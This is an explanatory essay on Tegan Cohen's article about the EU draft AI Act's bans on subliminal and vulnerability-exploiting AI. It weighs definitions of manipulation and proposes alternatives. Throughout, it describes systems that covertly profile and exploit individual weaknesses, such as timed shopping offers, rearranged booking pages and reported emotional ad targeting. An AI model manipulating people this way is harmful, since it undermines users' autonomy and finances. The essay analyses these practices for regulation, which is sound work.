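# Tegan Cohen's "Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence"

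## The 2021 draft law and the article's definition of manipulation

*Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is an article by Tegan Cohen, then a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, about the European Union's first attempt to ban AI systems that manipulate people. Cohen argues that the European Commission's draft bans focused on subliminal messages and on protecting a few listed groups, when the danger lies in systems that learn and exploit each user's weaknesses. Cohen thinks better rules would start from the assumption that anyone can be vulnerable.

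The article begins on page 203 of volume 20, issue 1 of SCRIPTed, a law and technology journal hosted by the University of Edinburgh. The issue is dated February 2023, though the journal's online record gives 1 March. The Commission, the EU's executive, had published the draft AI Act, formally the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating over it when the article appeared. Cohen expected the result to influence lawmakers well outside Europe, so the wording of two short clauses mattered a good deal.

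### The two bans, element by element

The draft sorted AI systems into four tiers of risk, with more rules for each higher tier. Makers of minimal- or low-risk systems, such as spam filters, would only be encouraged to write voluntary codes of conduct. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, would be subject to transparency rules. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, would have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping, risk management and human oversight. The top tier was a short list of uses that the Commission considered an unacceptable risk and proposed to ban.

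Stanford HAI's 2021 policy brief *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the four entries on the list: subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Only the first two concerned manipulation. Both applied to anyone who placed such a system on the market, put it into service or used it, and they shared a three-part structure.

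The two bans differ in their first part, which describes what the system does. Article 5(1)(a) covered systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". A technique is subliminal if it relies on a stimulus too faint or too brief for conscious perception. Grady (2022) quoted the ban's wording in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* to dismiss it as a product of unfounded fears about mind control. Article 5(1)(b) covered systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group of people, but only vulnerabilities due to age or physical or mental disability.

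Both bans also applied only to systems that acted "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour", so neither covered unintended influence.

Finally, the distortion had to cause, or be likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to the person influenced or to somebody else. Cohen points out that the drafting leaves unclear whether the provider must intend the harm as well as the distortion. Recital 16, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, suggests that a likelihood of harm is enough. But as Cohen reads it, the same recital presumes no link between the system and the harm where the harm comes from outside factors that neither the provider nor the user controls.

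Each ban applied only if all its elements were present, so the bans were narrower than they sound. Suppose a shopping app detects that a customer spends recklessly after midnight and times its offers to match. The first ban would not cover the app because the offers are visible, and the second would not because the customer, a healthy forty-year-old, is not in a protected group. The financial loss would also not meet the harm requirement in either ban unless the debts caused psychological harm.

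The Commission's illustration did not fit its wording well either. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president, explained the ban on subliminal techniques by describing a voice-assisted toy that talks a child into a dangerous act. The child can hear the toy, so nothing in the example is below the threshold of perception. It fits more naturally under the second ban because of the child's age.

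This confusion arose partly because neither the draft nor the preparatory documents defined manipulation. The Commission had justified both bans by the "significant potential" of such practices to manipulate people, and respondents to its 2020 public consultation had repeatedly complained about manipulation, in contexts ranging from price discrimination to threats to democracy. (The final Act names "manipulative or deceptive" techniques in the ban itself, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes.) Without an official definition, Cohen had to supply one before judging whether the bans fitted the problem.

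### From hidden influence to hidden intent

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped coin the term "nudge", calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Others have added that it must do so in a socially unacceptable way. Cohen partly agrees with both definitions but objects that "sufficiently" and "socially unacceptable" leave too much to personal judgment, since anyone who wants to regulate manipulation has to state what makes it unacceptable.

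Cohen starts instead from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), who distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion in *Online Manipulation* by what the target can see. They observe that someone can influence a decision by changing the options or by changing how the person understands them. A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can argue that long summer evenings bring in more customers, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, since the staff see what she is doing and remain free to refuse. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option, but they still understand their situation and make the decision themselves. If she has no authority to fire anyone and is bluffing, she manipulates them, because they know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how. Manipulation interferes with how people make up their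 minds, and they can't take account of it because they don't know it is there.

Cohen takes from this account the ideas that manipulation is hidden influence and that it exploits "cognitive, emotional, or other decision-making vulnerabilities". Susser and colleagues treat only hiddenness as strictly necessary. For them, exploiting a vulnerability is the usual means, and targeting a particular person's vulnerability makes the manipulation worse. Cohen first agrees that manipulation "often" exploits a weakness, but in the next paragraph writes as if every attempt did. The difference is small in practice, because Susser and colleagues count even a lack of information as a vulnerability. But the stronger version suits Cohen's argument, which is largely about how machine learning changes the search for weaknesses.

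Openly exploiting a weakness does not count as manipulation under Cohen's definition. Cohen draws here on *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019), a philosophical study of devices and apps that help people change their own behaviour, such as an app for drinking less. Susser and colleagues reserve the word "persuasion" for appeals to reasons, but Jacobs lets it include framing, emotional appeals and peer pressure on three conditions. The influence must not block or significantly burden any option. The person must know that someone is deliberately influencing them, and by what mechanism. The influence must also serve the person's interests and match their own goals. An app that meets these conditions and uses peer pressure to help someone quit smoking is therefore persuasive technology, even though it exploits a weakness.

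Cohen keeps the match with personal goals and the awareness of intent but drops the awareness of mechanism, and this omission has consequences later.

To specify what must be covert in manipulation, Cohen turns to Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), which argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Bělohrad separates the content of an appeal, meaning the information that the manipulator openly communicates, from the intent behind it. Hiding the intent makes an appeal manipulative, even if the content is in full view.

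Cohen illustrates the distinction with examples about smoking. A government that bans the sale of tobacco is coercing smokers, who lose an option and know who took it away. A government that puts gruesome warning labels on cigarette packets is using persuasion. The labels work on fear, but anyone who sees one can tell that the authorities want smokers to stop. Flashing pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond during a film would be manipulation. The message and the worthy aim are the same as those of the labels, but the audience perceives neither the pictures nor the attempt to influence them. A tobacco company also manipulates teenagers when it pays social media influencers to place its products in their posts, hoping that teenagers will take up smoking. The teenagers can see the cigarettes, but they have no reason to suspect a sales pitch in posts that they expect to show someone's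 ordinary life.

The warning labels show which parts of the definition decide whether an influence is manipulative. Cohen classes the label as persuasion even for a contented smoker, who does not share the government's goal, so Jacobs's condition about matching goals is not met. The smoker also does not need to know any psychology. Sunstein had asked whether defining manipulation by hiddenness would require the government to disclose the mental mechanism that makes a disgusting picture effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it would not, because people rely on reliable assumptions, and the average person can guess why the picture is there and roughly how it works. The same picture would become manipulation if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the labels, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking.

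Cohen claims in passing that hidden content always means hidden intent, which is a little too strong. A cinema could put up a notice that tonight's film contains anti-smoking images too brief to see, and the audience would then know the intent without seeing the content. If anything, this exception helps Cohen's case, because under the article's definition, whether the images are manipulative depends on the notice and not on their speed.

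### Manipulation for a person's own good

Under this definition, manipulation can be well-intentioned, and a system that covertly steers people away from gambling may do them good. The harm manipulation does varies with the setting. People steered into gambling lose money and perhaps peace of mind. When a system steers people into voting for a candidate or staying at home, the choice is no longer their own, and if this happens widely, the election loses legitimacy.

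Cohen holds that it wrongs them anyway. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, had argued that the deeper harm of manipulation, beyond any economic loss, is its challenge to autonomy. Cohen develops this idea. A person can examine the aim behind an attempt at influence, and decide whether to share it, only if they can see the attempt. Even if the system's objective matches the person's own, the match is a coincidence, because the system operates without regard to what the person wants.

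Cohen allows for an exception, since concern for a person's welfare, or for other people's, may sometimes outweigh the intrusion on that person's autonomy. But covertly exploiting a weakness must then be the best or only option, better than persuasion and even coercion, and Cohen expects such situations to be rare. Philosophers would call this a *pro tanto* position, meaning that manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Jacobs is stricter and treats manipulation as always impermissible.

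Others think even the *pro tanto* view is too harsh. Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), gives the example of a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision, which seems to support her autonomy more than it undermines it. Tegan Cohen could put the case under the exception, and Noggle finds it plausible that the friend would have done better to find an honest way of helping. If so, something was wrong with the tactic even though it was justified. This is probably enough for regulation, because a legislator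 needs a presumption against covert influence and some room for emergencies, but doesn't need to decide whether the friend did a small wrong or none.

### What machine learning adds

Cohen concedes that people have manipulated each other throughout history and that no one will stop it. The case for a separate law on manipulation by AI rests on three features of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn patterns from data.

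The most important capability is finding weaknesses particular to one person. A human manipulator relies on knowing the victim or on general findings about cognitive bias. A machine learning system can draw on a detailed behavioural profile that phones, sensors and online trackers constantly update. It can use this profile to predict the person's weaknesses, try an appeal, observe the response and adjust. It can also change the environment in which the person makes decisions. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Cohen cites, observed that human manipulators cannot tailor their appearance or environment to each target in this way.

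Automated advertising systems also match ads with millions of consumers in less than a second. Facebook's documentation, which Cohen quotes, describes models that predict how likely a person is to take the action an advertiser wants, based on their behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the ad and the time of day. This scale also removes a protection that people used to have. Most shoppers know why a price ends in 99 cents, because everyone sees the same price tags and journalists have written about them. When an ad appears only to the few people the system has selected, people have no shared experience to discuss and are much less likely to expose the trick.

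The third feature is tirelessness, which Cohen takes from Jacobs's remark that a computer "does not get tired, discouraged or frustrated like humans do". It is the weakest of the three as an argument about manipulation. Jacobs was writing about persuasive technology, and persistence is as useful to an app that reminds people to take their pills as to one designed to get their money. Persistence also has nothing to do with concealment, since nagging is persistent but open.

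### Must manipulation be hidden?

Nagging is one of the standard counterexamples to definitions like Cohen's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle lists it with peer pressure and guilt trips as tactics that people commonly call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. He thinks the version that Cohen adopts, in which only the intent has to be hidden, has the same problem. Parents know what a teenager who nags for a new phone wants, and adolescents who press a friend to smoke are just as open about their aim. Gregory Whitfield has proposed a weaker requirement, that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but Noggle doubts that nagging or peer pressure depends on deniability.

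Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, presses the objection hardest. He borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which an employee wants a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse and so lose a promotion. The employee drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of his intentions. In Klenk's own case, Zaire, an online marketing expert with no plans for children, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

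Susser and colleagues have an answer to such cases. Suppose your friends put excellent martinis in front of you, knowing that you love martinis and shouldn't drink. If you cannot resist, they have coerced you. If you can resist but don't, you have let bad reasons persuade you. Either way, you knew what they were doing and the choice was yours. This answer is acceptable for martinis among friends but much less convincing for the recovering alcoholic, whose colleague identified her weakness and exploited it. Nobody forced her to drink, and saying that he persuaded her leaves out most of what is wrong with his behaviour.

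Klenk also has an objection that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation is successfully hidden influence, then a target who sees through the attempt has not been manipulated, so whether the same conduct counts as manipulation depends on the target's alertness or luck. Worse, this definition suggests that targets are partly to blame when they fail to notice. It also encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the perpetrators. The last point should especially worry Cohen, who wants to stop placing the burden of resistance on individuals.

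Klenk himself supplies a good reply for Cohen here, though, which is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, so that a failed attempt still counts and the target's alertness makes no difference. Klenk accepts that this removes the conceptual and moral problems. But he thinks it a poor option for Susser and colleagues, who insist that manipulation is a "success concept", meaning that nobody has manipulated you until your decision is affected. Even they adopt something close to it in *Online Manipulation*, where they focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, because effects on the target are so difficult to establish. Cohen writes of manipulation attempts from the start and can accept the amendment with almost no change to the argument. The amended definition also suits a law about what companies build and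 sell.

The best response to the remaining counterexamples is to be modest about the definition's purpose. According to Noggle, Sunstein doubts that anyone can capture the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, and argues that a legal right against manipulation needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms a government should regulate. A law against covert exploitation does not have to cover nagging parents. Klenk's alternative would serve a legislator less well. He defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do it. This definition handles the cases of Zaire and the alcoholic, but it also covers parents who coax small children, often quite properly, as Klenk suspects. A philosopher who wants a morally neutral concept can accept this,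 but anyone drafting a ban would need a second test to separate the permissible cases from the rest.

Zaire's case still counts somewhat against Cohen's definition because it is so ordinary. Most people know that an online advertisement is meant to sell them something, but they usually don't know which of their weaknesses the system has found or why the advertisement appeared when it did. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which Uber showed drivers who tried to log off a message such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The drivers almost certainly knew that Uber wanted them to keep driving. They were less likely to notice that the figure was arbitrary and that the message exploited people's known preoccupation with reaching goals. If manipulation requires hidden intent, Uber was persuading them. Jacobs's fuller condition also requires awareness of the mechanism, so it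 would count against Uber, but applied strictly it would also count against a warning label whose psychology the smoker has never thought about. Cohen's definition gives the right answer about the label, but it may fail to cover a system whose purpose is disclosed and whose methods are hidden.

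## The article's case against the two proposed bans

The Commission's ban on subliminal techniques applied only if people could not consciously perceive the stimulus itself, so hidden intent or hidden methods were not enough. Cohen's main objection is that this is the wrong test, because people consciously see the personalised advertisements that influence them. The article also argues that the test would be very hard to apply even to the techniques it was written for, though some parts of that argument are stronger than others.

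### Whether subliminal techniques work

In briefings, the Commission illustrated the ban with an inaudible sound that pushes truck drivers to drive for longer than is safe, with an AI system choosing the frequency for maximum effect. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis of the proposal, that such examples "border on the fantastical". To enforce the ban, a regulator would have had to show that an unperceived stimulus changed someone's behaviour, and that this change caused or was likely to cause harm. EU broadcasting law requires much less proof, because member states must prohibit subliminal techniques in commercial communications whether or not they affect anyone.

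Cohen describes the evidence for subliminal persuasion as mixed. The most famous evidence comes from the market researcher James Vicary, who claimed in 1957 that he had raised sales at a cinema by flashing "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat Popcorn" on the screen for 1/3000 of a second. He reported increases of 18.1% for Coca-Cola and 57.1% for popcorn, figures that the review *Subliminal Priming* repeats. Cohen mentions the claim but not that Vicary retreated from it in 1962. Scientific American reports that he admitted faking the study, while Ornes (2008), in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, quotes a milder confession that the data were "too small to be meaningful".

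Later experiments have found small effects. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a study of subliminal advertising, cites a meta-analysis that puts the effect at about *r* = 0.06. Squaring that figure shows that the hidden message explains less than half of one per cent of the variation in people's choices. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) report in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* that the effects also tend to vanish within a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions that a person already intends.

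If subliminal techniques barely work, a ban on them does little harm, and the objection is that the Commission used one of its two bans on a minor threat. But a tiny average effect can hide larger effects on some people. The Red Bull study found that sensitivity to subliminal advertising varies with how strongly a person seeks sensation, so a system that profiles personalities could pick out susceptible people. Cohen sees a similar danger in software that detects fatigue, which someone could misuse to find the moments when a person is most open to subliminal messages.

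### Noticed, unnoticed and unattended

Proving that a stimulus was subliminal is also difficult. Investigators learn about a hidden message if its maker confesses or somebody notices it. Lawbreakers are unlikely to confess, and a message that somebody has noticed has arguably been consciously perceived. Grady, who criticized the ban for different reasons, made a similar point for the Center for Data Innovation (2022) about the arrow hidden in the FedEx logo, which people overlook until somebody points it out.

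This is more a practical problem than a paradox. An inspector who stops a film at each frame can find an image that remains invisible to the cinema audience. But somebody must have a reason to look, and if a system shows each user something different, there is no single version to inspect.

The argument from attention is much stronger. What people perceive depends on what they attend to. A KFC television commercial showed a chicken burger with a US dollar bill tucked into the lettuce, and many people speculated that the company wanted viewers to associate the burger with wealth. Cohen thinks "obscure" or "unattended" describes the bill better than "subliminal", because a viewer who studied the lettuce could see it. But people sometimes fail to see an unexpected object in full view, which is called inattentional blindness, and Cohen cites evidence that the object can still influence how they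 perform a later task. The visible bill could therefore influence a viewer who didn't notice it, as a subliminal image is supposed to do.

Cohen's best example is a budget airline's booking page. It comes from Harry Brignull, who documents the manipulative web designs known as dark patterns. The airline selects a seat for the customer at extra cost and mentions only in small print at the bottom of the page that customers can skip this step for free.

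Suppose the airline now uses a machine learning system to rearrange the page for each visitor, so that the free option is least conspicuous to those most likely to miss it. The airline intends to change what people buy, which largely meets the ban's intent requirement. It is unclear whether the technique is subliminal. A careful reader will find the words on the screen, which suggests that it is not, but a tired customer who never sees them is no better off than one who was shown them for a millisecond. If the ban protects the tired customer, it also covers a lot of ordinary small print. Otherwise, the airline may distract customers from the free option, even though it may not get the same result by showing that option too briefly to read. Either way, the ban doesn't apply here, because it requires physical or psychological harm, and paying for an unwanted seat is neither.

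Even for a person paying full attention, the boundary of consciousness is not sharp. Psychologists define the absolute threshold as the weakest stimulation that a person can detect on 50% of trials, so people can still notice a stimulus below it fairly often. For example, a flashed slogan that a viewer detects 40% of the time is below that viewer's threshold. But if the cinema repeats the slogan every five seconds, as Vicary said he did, the viewer gets ten chances to see it in less than a minute. If those chances are independent, the probability of missing all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

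The threshold also differs between people, and in the same person it shifts with tiredness, hunger, motivation and surroundings. A regulator would therefore have to decide "for whom or how many and at what times" a stimulus must be subliminal, and the draft gave no guidance on this.

Laboratory research since the article appeared has mostly supported Cohen here. *The Subliminal Threshold Estimation Procedure (STEP)* found that the usual methods of calibrating a stimulus set the threshold too high or too low. It also offers a method that works better, at least with volunteers in a laboratory. More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what they are measuring. Volunteers may insist that they saw nothing, yet guess what was on the screen more often than chance would predict. As the review *New methods, old questions* explains, researchers who use an "objective" threshold treat the successful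 guesses as a sign of awareness, while those who use a "subjective" threshold accept the volunteers' reports and conclude that they perceived the stimulus unconsciously. A company would therefore be convicted on this evidence only under the subjective threshold.

### The average person and the actual person

Courts often deal with differences between people by imagining a standard person, such as the "reasonable person" or the "average consumer". A court could ask whether someone with average senses would have perceived the stimulus. Cohen objects that this test gives the least protection to people whose perception is below average, whether permanently or temporarily. It also ignores the individual differences that machine learning is good at finding and that manipulative systems use. Cohen quotes the legal scholar Wendy Parker's observation that one function of such standards is "to eliminate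 idiosyncrasies".

The alternative, asking what the particular user perceived, would expose providers to claims over lapses their systems did not cause. Users overlook things for many reasons, and someone who missed a notice because of a sleepless night would have a case against the provider.

The law could take a middle course between these two standards by holding providers responsible only for lapses that their systems caused or deliberately sought out. Cohen comes close to this position, agreeing that a manipulator who induces a lapse of attention should answer for the resulting harm. But once a court asks whether the system caused or sought out the lapse, it no longer matters whether the stimulus fell below a perceptual threshold. The wrong lies in detecting or creating the weakness, so the ban does not need the word "subliminal". The case against the first ban seems to me to succeed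 on this point, without relying on the more doubtful claim that nobody could ever prove a stimulus was subliminal.

### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

The second ban did cover the exploitation of weaknesses, but only those due to age or disability. Everyone else had to rely on existing law, on the assumption that adults with reasonable information can look after themselves. Cohen objects that the ban treats the members of each listed group as alike and ignores weaknesses outside those groups. EU consumer law has the same fault in a milder form. It recognises vulnerable consumers, but judges a practice by its effect on the average member of their group, so an unusually anxious teenager gets only the protection designed for a typical one.

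Lengthening the list would not help much. During the negotiations, the Council presidency proposed adding people who are vulnerable because of their economic or social situation, but Cohen says in a footnote that this does not change the analysis. The shopper who spends recklessly after midnight may be prosperous and well connected, and may be sensible again by morning.

Cohen's evidence that companies can find such moments is a Facebook Australia pitch document that leaked in 2017. In it, the company told advertisers that it could infer when young users felt stressed, anxious or useless, and could reach them at moments of insecurity, such as when they were interested in "working out and losing weight". Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) denied that the company offered tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data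 to help marketers understand how people express themselves, but conceded that the research had bypassed the company's review process.

Later disclosures have weakened the denial without settling the matter. Wynn-Williams (2025), a former policy director at Facebook, told the US Senate in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that emotional targeting was widespread at the company. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the company, now Meta, about internal messages on how to answer the 2017 story. In them, a vice-president asked whether Facebook really couldn't confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or mood, and the deputy chief privacy officer replied, "correct, unfortunately". This exchange is hard to reconcile with the company's flat public denial, though it does not prove that the targeting took place. Meta had not disputed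 the messages by September 2025, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025). Grassley was still asking for a full response in July 2026 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026).

Cohen uses the episode only to illustrate a risk, so the argument holds even if the denial was true. The example is slightly awkward, though, because Wynn-Williams describes the targets as thirteen to seventeen years old, and the second ban might well have protected them because of their age if psychological harm was likely. The ban would not protect a thirty-year-old woman about whom a system drew the same inference. Even for the teenagers, the pitch offered advertisers the moment of insecurity, which a person's age does not reveal.

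Cohen wants the law to treat every target of manipulation as potentially vulnerable, instead of singling out protected groups. The idea comes from the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who regards vulnerability as a universal part of being human. This alone gives legislators little to work with, because a law that treats everyone as vulnerable must still define when someone has been wronged. Cohen therefore adds the bioethicist Florencia Luna's view that vulnerability comes in "layers, not labels", meaning that situations can make a person vulnerable and that someone vulnerable in one may be secure in another. Applied to AI, this means looking at how a particular person's traits interact with a particular system. For example, the midnight shopper's weakness becomes dangerous only in combination with an app that is built to find it.

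Cohen insists that none of this means giving up on autonomy. The group model implies that people are either vulnerable and need the state's protection, and sometimes its interference, or autonomous and able to fend for themselves. Cohen thinks this is a false choice because people who make their own decisions still have limited attention and depend on their surroundings. People therefore should not be responsible for resisting attempts to manipulate them, which is also why Cohen distrusts disclosure and consent.

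### What the harm requirement left out

Both bans required actual or likely physical or psychological harm. Cohen doubts that regulators could often establish the causal link, because it is hard to explain why a deep learning system showed a user something and hard to foresee the effects. This doubt may be too pessimistic, since the draft accepted *likely* harm. A regulator could compare outcomes for thousands of users who saw one version of a page with outcomes for those who saw another, without explaining how the system determined which version to show.

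Outside factors are a more serious obstacle. Under recital 16, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote it, intention "may not be presumed" where external factors distort the person's behaviour. Cohen reads this as a rule about causation, although strictly it is about proving intent. The effect is similar, because without intent there is no breach. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of dating apps and online markets, where discriminatory ratings arise from the behaviour of users together with the system. They also point out that one company may classify people by emotion while another, further down the chain, uses the classification to do damage.

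Harm can build up over months without any one event being serious enough to count. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare the draft unfavourably with domestic abuse law, which increasingly covers patterns of control instead of isolated incidents. Harm can also be collective, and Cohen's main example is elections. A campaign that manipulates a million voters may damage the institutions that depend on their votes without harming any of the voters physically or mentally.

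Risto Uuk had proposed adding "societal harm" to the list a year earlier in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a position paper from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. Uuk suggested limiting the term by tying it to democracy, the rule of law and equality, or by borrowing the notion of systemic risk from the EU's rules for very large online platforms. The addition would bring election manipulation within the ban, but it would also make violations harder to prove, since harm to a democracy is harder to show than harm to a person.

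Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius would rather not use harm tests at all. They mention a Canadian privacy law that allows companies to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Cohen's objection to standard persons does not apply to this law, because the Canadian test concerns whether the company's purpose is acceptable, not what an average target would have noticed.

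### Whether a better definition could have saved the ban

Uuk also proposed deleting "subliminal techniques" so that the ban would cover any manipulative technique. In his example, which is close to Cohen's thinking, a system uses a sensor on a water bottle to infer that someone is thirsty and shows them a Coca-Cola commercial at that moment. They may not know that an algorithm chose the moment, but they can see the commercial, so it isn't subliminal. Deleting the phrase would bring this case within the ban, but the ban would then depend entirely on the meaning of "manipulative". Uuk's list of manipulative traits is broad enough to include a video that starts automatically and a message that your friends like something. Cohen's definition is narrower and would give a court more guidance.

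Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, examined the draft using cognitive psychology and found that it omitted whole mechanisms of manipulation. Of these, Cohen discusses preference change the least. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that makes the same case, explains that a recommender system learns from what people do and then changes what they see, which changes what they want. Eventually it is hard to tell whether the system is predicting their preferences or producing them. This is a problem for any account that judges a system by whether it serves the user's own goals, as Cohen's partly does, because the system may have supplied those goals.

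The post also defines vulnerability as an exploitable deviation from other people on some measurable psychological trait. This definition captures the individual differences that the second ban missed, but Fineman's view better covers weaknesses that everybody shares, such as a tendency to overlook small print. Franklin and colleagues also wanted the list of harms to include lost time, which would have brought in many systems that merely keep people scrolling.

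Unlike Uuk, Bermúdez and colleagues tried to keep the word "subliminal" by defining it more broadly. They accept most of the criticisms of the ordinary definition, including the one about variable thresholds. They call a technique subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs, even if the stimulus itself is in full view. For support, they cite recital 16 of a November 2022 Council draft, which mentioned "other subliminal techniques" that people may be unable to resist even when they are aware of them.

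This definition no longer depends on perceptual thresholds, and it answers Cohen's complaint that the ban covered only hidden content. The airline page would count as subliminal if customers predictably failed to realise how it was steering them. Uber's messages to its drivers would count on the same condition, though Cohen's own definition may miss them.

The definition leaves the question about standards open, because it refers to what "the person" is likely to be unaware of without specifying which person. Bermúdez and colleagues say that a technique must produce unawareness predictably, which works well for a page that fools most visitors but less well for a system that finds the few it can fool. They do count personalised messages refined through repeated testing, but they leave the measures needed to identify subliminal influence to future research. Their work, which Huawei funded,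 offers the definition as ethical guidance for designers, not as a test of legal compliance. A company facing fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover could reasonably object to a meaning of "subliminal" that includes things everyone can see.

Their defence against the charge that the ban is too broad causes the most trouble. They reply that it would still apply only to techniques that materially distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause physical or psychological harm, so companies could keep using harmless ones. But Cohen, Uuk, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius all consider this requirement too narrow. The airline page would count as subliminal but would remain legal because of this requirement.

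## Why the article distrusts consent, and the rules it proposes

For adults whom neither ban protected, the Commission pointed to existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services. In its explanatory memorandum to the 2021 draft, it said these laws guarantee that people "are properly informed" and free to refuse profiling. Cohen thinks these laws rely on people to defend themselves against influence that they cannot foresee and often cannot detect.

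### Why notices and consent fall short

Privacy notices come too early to help people judge how their data will be used. Someone who accepts the terms of a sleep tracker in January cannot know that in June another company will use the data to find the nights when she is tired and likely to overspend. Few people could read all the notices anyway, since together they run to thousands of pages. Many services also require users to hand over behavioural data as a condition of use.

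Reading everything and refusing every cookie doesn't solve the problem either, because other people share data about themselves. A machine learning model might learn from a representative sample that people with certain visible habits tend to gamble when they are lonely. It can then make the same prediction about anyone with those habits, including someone who has disclosed almost nothing else.

Information is more useful at the moment of influence, and Cohen gives the EU some credit for requiring it in advertising. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users "meaningful information" about why they are seeing an advertisement, which will often reveal what the advertiser wants. But the platforms' explanations had so far been vague, and the rule does not cover other techniques, such as the layout of a booking page.

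The Commission also relied on the right to refuse profiling. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that targeting an advertisement can itself be such a decision if it exploits knowledge of someone's vulnerabilities. On that reading, Article 22 could cover some manipulation, even though manipulation influences a decision that the person makes. Their example was advertising high-interest loans to a person in financial difficulty, which is close to Cohen's concern. But the right does not apply if the person has consented, so the protection again depends on the notices.

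Consumer law requires businesses to disclose what an average consumer needs to know, and it has the same weakness as the other standards based on an average person that Cohen criticises. Cohen accepts that these laws will sometimes help a small minority resist manipulation. Others will spend time and effort trying to detect it, or withdraw from online life.

### The proposals, applied to an app for drinking less

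Cohen sketches an alternative "in broad strokes", beginning with a warning that a badly drafted ban could block useful research. Small companies that cannot afford a large fine might also abandon products that legislators never meant to prohibit. The proposals therefore start by narrowing what the law would restrict. Jacobs's example of an app that helps people cut down on alcohol, which Cohen borrows, shows how the proposals fit together.

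The law would restrict only influence that a system tailors to an individual through profiling. Every shop and website has to arrange its goods somehow, and Cohen agrees with Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler that no arrangement is neutral. A nudge that works the same way on everybody, such as a health ministry's poster about safe drinking, would remain legal because the public can see it and argue about it. The app would need an exemption if it worked out from a user's records that she drinks most on Fridays after a bad week and messaged her just before she left the office, because it would be using an individual weakness inferred from her data.

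Cohen would exempt systems from the restriction on manipulative AI if they help people pursue a goal they chose themselves, even one that is bad for them. An app that helps people drink more alcohol would qualify, although other laws might prohibit it. The restriction is meant to protect people's own decisions, so Cohen does not want it to overrule them.

The user must also know which techniques the app uses and expressly consent to them. In Jacobs's version, the app asks her separately to agree to record her daily drinking and to receive up to five text messages a day. Cohen suggests that designers might also disclose that a system gives rewards or rearranges what the user sees according to her behaviour. Jacobs's account of persuasion requires people to know how they are being influenced. Cohen had dropped that requirement, and this rule restores it only for techniques that serve an objective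 the user has selected. Uber's drivers did not ask the company to help them work longer hours. If they could tell what its messages were for, neither the consent rule nor the restriction on hidden objectives would clearly apply.

Thaler and Sunstein use "sludge" for friction that keeps people from what would benefit them, but Cohen wants a little of it when people opt in, just enough to make them think before they let a system influence their behaviour. There should be none when they want to stop. The drinker might have to answer each question on a separate screen before she starts using the app, but she should be able to switch it off with one tap.

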